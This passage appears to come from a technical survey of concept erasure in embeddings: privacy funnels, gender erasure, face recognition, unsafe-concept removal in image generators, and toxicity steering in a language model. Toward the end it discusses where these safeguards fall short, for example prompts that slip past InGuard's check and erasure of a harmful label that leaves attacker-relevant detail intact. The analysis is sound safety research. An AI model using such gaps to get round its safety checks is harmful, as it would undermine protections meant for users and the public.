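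Suppose women and men are equally common in a set of biographies. Women's biographies produce vector x₁ 70% of the time and x₂ 30% of the time, and men's produce x₃ 70% of the time and x₄ 30% of the time. The eraser's output, Z, is A for x₁ or x₃ and B for x₂ or x₄. Z has the same distribution for both groups, so gender cannot be inferred from it. Z keeps 0.88 bits of information about X, the most possible when all information about gender is removed.

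If the men's vectors are equally common instead, the eraser has to split some of the men's or women's vectors between values of Z. It first sets a common distribution for Z, such as A and B half the time each. It then matches each group's vectors to these values by minimum entropy coupling, which preserves as much information as possible by finding the joint distribution with the least entropy. Finding the exact coupling is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum. Here, x₃ always becomes A, x₄ and x₂ always become B, and x₁ becomes A five times out of seven and B otherwise. Z contains no information about gender and keeps 0.70 bits of information about the vectors, below the ceiling of 0.94.

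*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* concludes that the ceiling is out of reach when the groups' distributions differ in this way. But this is true only for deterministic erasers or if Z has too few values. With a third value, C, the eraser can reach it:

- A stands for x₃, and for x₁ five times out of seven.
- B stands for x₁ the rest of the time, and for x₄ two times out of five.
- C stands for x₂, and for x₄ the rest of the time.

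For both genders, the three values then occur 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. Anyone who knows the gender can work out the vector from Z, so Z keeps all 0.94 bits. This is another use of the functional representation lemma.

The paper also treats t·I(X;S)/H(X) as the least leakage for an eraser that must retain t bits. Calmon and colleagues proved only that this is an upper bound on the least leakage. When groups share no vectors, the least leakage equals their lower bound, because an eraser can mix two representations as before.

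A result that reaches the ceiling may not be useful, because the method pairs vectors by probability, regardless of meaning. In the first example, suppose x₁ is a female nurse, x₂ a female surgeon, x₃ a male surgeon and x₄ a male nurse. A then means "nurse if a woman, surgeon if a man", and B means the opposite. Z keeps 0.88 bits about the vector but none about the profession. To preserve information about the profession, a designer has to consider it when choosing the pairs.

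The experiments began with artificial three-dimensional vectors, 10,000 for each of two groups. The new erasers had no measured leakage of the attribute. They reached the ceiling on retained information when the groups had matching distributions, but fell short of it when the distributions differed. The linear methods, INLP and LEACE, kept a lot of information but leaked the attribute, while two earlier non-linear methods hid the attribute but lost much of the other information.

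The researchers then erased gender from GloVe word vectors, and religion from vectors for online comments. The 3,072-entry comment vectors came from text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4. The comments were about five named religions, with all others grouped together. In both tests, the new erasers leaked less of the erased information than the other methods and kept about as much of the remaining information as the non-linear ones. A classifier trained on the erased comment vectors gave toxicity scores that depended less on religion, with only a small increase in error. However, perfect erasure is guaranteed only if the distributions are known, and the researchers had to estimate them from samples.

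### A learned funnel for faces

Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024), in *Deep Privacy Funnel Model*, applied the privacy funnel to face recognition. An existing recognition model turns each photograph into 512 numbers, X. A new encoder turns these into Z, and the training rewards retained information while penalizing leakage:

maximize I(X;Z) − α·I(S;Z).

A higher α puts more weight on hiding S. Both quantities are hard to compute, so the method estimates them from how well one trained network reconstructs X from Z and how well another predicts S.

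In the results below, S is gender. The matching rate is the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts as matches, at a threshold where it also accepts 10% of different-person pairs. The researchers measured this rate on a separate collection of faces from the one they used for training.

| Weight on leakage, α | Faces matched | Estimated leakage | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
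| no funnel | 99.6% | 0.96 bits | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 93.8% | 0.68 bits | 91.7% |
| 1 | 84.0% | 0.68 bits | 85.9% |
| 10 | 61.0% | 0.59 bits | 60.5% |

The funnel reduced the accuracy of gender guesses to near chance, but only by making the system miss about four in ten genuine matches. When S was race, with six categories, the highest α cut the estimated leakage from 2.36 to 0.83 bits and lowered the matching rate to 61.4%.

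This loss is far larger than the theoretical minimum. A person's identity determines their gender label, so hiding the label perfectly removes about one bit of information about identity. Identifying one person among 1,000 takes about ten bits, so about nine could in principle remain. A practical system also has to handle people who weren't in the training data, but the method itself probably caused much of the loss.

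The last two columns of the table are also hard to reconcile. If Z leaks 0.59 bits about gender, 0.41 bits of uncertainty remain. For a two-valued attribute, the best possible classifier's error rate is at most half that number, so it should be right at least 79% of the time. Either the classifier that scored 60.5% was weak or the leakage estimate was too high. In a version where Z had 128 numbers, the leakage estimate was too low. A classifier guessed gender correctly 89% of the time, which requires at least 0.5 bits of leakage, but the estimate was 0.43 bits. The figures are more useful for comparing settings than for measuring privacy.

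### Unsafe concepts in image prompts

Researchers have made similar edits in image generators to block harmful content. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which guide a second model as it draws the picture. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced a sanitizer that cleans the vectors before drawing begins, and compared it with eleven other methods on five datasets. The paper reports that the sanitizer achieved the best overall balance between blocking unsafe images and following the prompt. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) instead adjusts the vectors during drawing, so the correction can take the developing image into account.

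*InGuard* (2026) first checks the prompt for several kinds of risk, including pornography, gore and protected characters. If it flags one, it takes vectors for words that describe the concept and removes everything in the prompt's vectors that points in those directions. For a single concept direction c of length 1, the edit is

z = x − (c·x)c.

The system applies only the directions for the flagged risk, to avoid disturbing unrelated content. A prompt that the check misses goes through unchanged.

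*LEACE* proves that this kind of edit hides a concept from linear classifiers only if the removed directions cover the whole difference between the mean vectors of safe and unsafe prompts. Suppose the means differ by (3, 1) and the concept word points along (1, 0). After the edit, the means still differ by (0, 1), so a linear classifier can still detect the concept. InGuard also leaves the vectors of padding and other structural tokens unchanged. These may still carry the concept, since a text encoder mixes information between tokens.

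*DTVI* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a second step. After removing the unsafe directions, the method restores the vector's original length and pushes the vector away from the average unsafe prompt, with a limit on how far it can move. This step relies on evidence that safe and unsafe prompts are easy to separate linearly in the vectors of CLIP, a widely used text encoder.

Erasing a harmful subject is easier with images because the harmful part is often something visible that the rest of the scene doesn't depend on. If a prompt asks for a gory street scene, the generator can still draw the street without the gore.

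### Making a language model less toxic

Simai and colleagues also tested their method on text generation, using prompts that tend to produce toxic continuations. They trained the encoder and decoder on toxicity-labeled vectors from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. For each new word, the decoder computes a toxic and a non-toxic version of the current vector. The system then adds the difference between them, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the original vector.

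| Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

The strongest edit cut toxicity by 89% but made the text less similar to the prompt. It also doubled perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, adding one bit of surprisal per token. Part of this increase is harmless, since any change to the output makes it less likely under the unedited model. The best rival method reached the same toxicity at about the same similarity to the prompt, but with a higher perplexity of 7.66.

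This experiment steers the model but doesn't erase anything. Simai and colleagues kept the original vector because replacing it at every word can make reconstruction errors build up. The edited vector may still contain everything the original did, so lower toxicity isn't evidence of lower leakage.

Toxicity is also largely a matter of style. A model could explain how to exploit a server in perfectly polite language.

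### From a label to an open-ended subject

Gender in these datasets has two values, and every biography is labeled. The harmful part of a dual-use request may be any combination of product, version, component and target. An eraser needs examples of each value it has to hide, and each additional value can make linear erasure remove one more dimension. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so erasing a list of 769 product versions could remove them all. Every request would then have the same vector, which would carry no information about the request.

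If a developer reduces S to a single label for whether a request is harmful, as the image and toxicity methods do, a representation can be independent of that label and still contain everything an attacker needs. In the three-bit example, erasing the label needn't remove the flawed component or the operating system from the vectors. Erasing it could even increase the danger, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests has to recognize them first.

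The erasure results for gender are most relevant when the harmful detail is a separate attribute that the helpful answer does not need, such as the operating system in that example. The penetration tester needs the exploit itself, so a closer comparison is the experiment with parts of speech, where the erased attribute was essential to the task. Consistent with this comparison, Ko and colleagues found that unlearning with RMU, which also disrupts internal vectors, damaged knowledge of virology.
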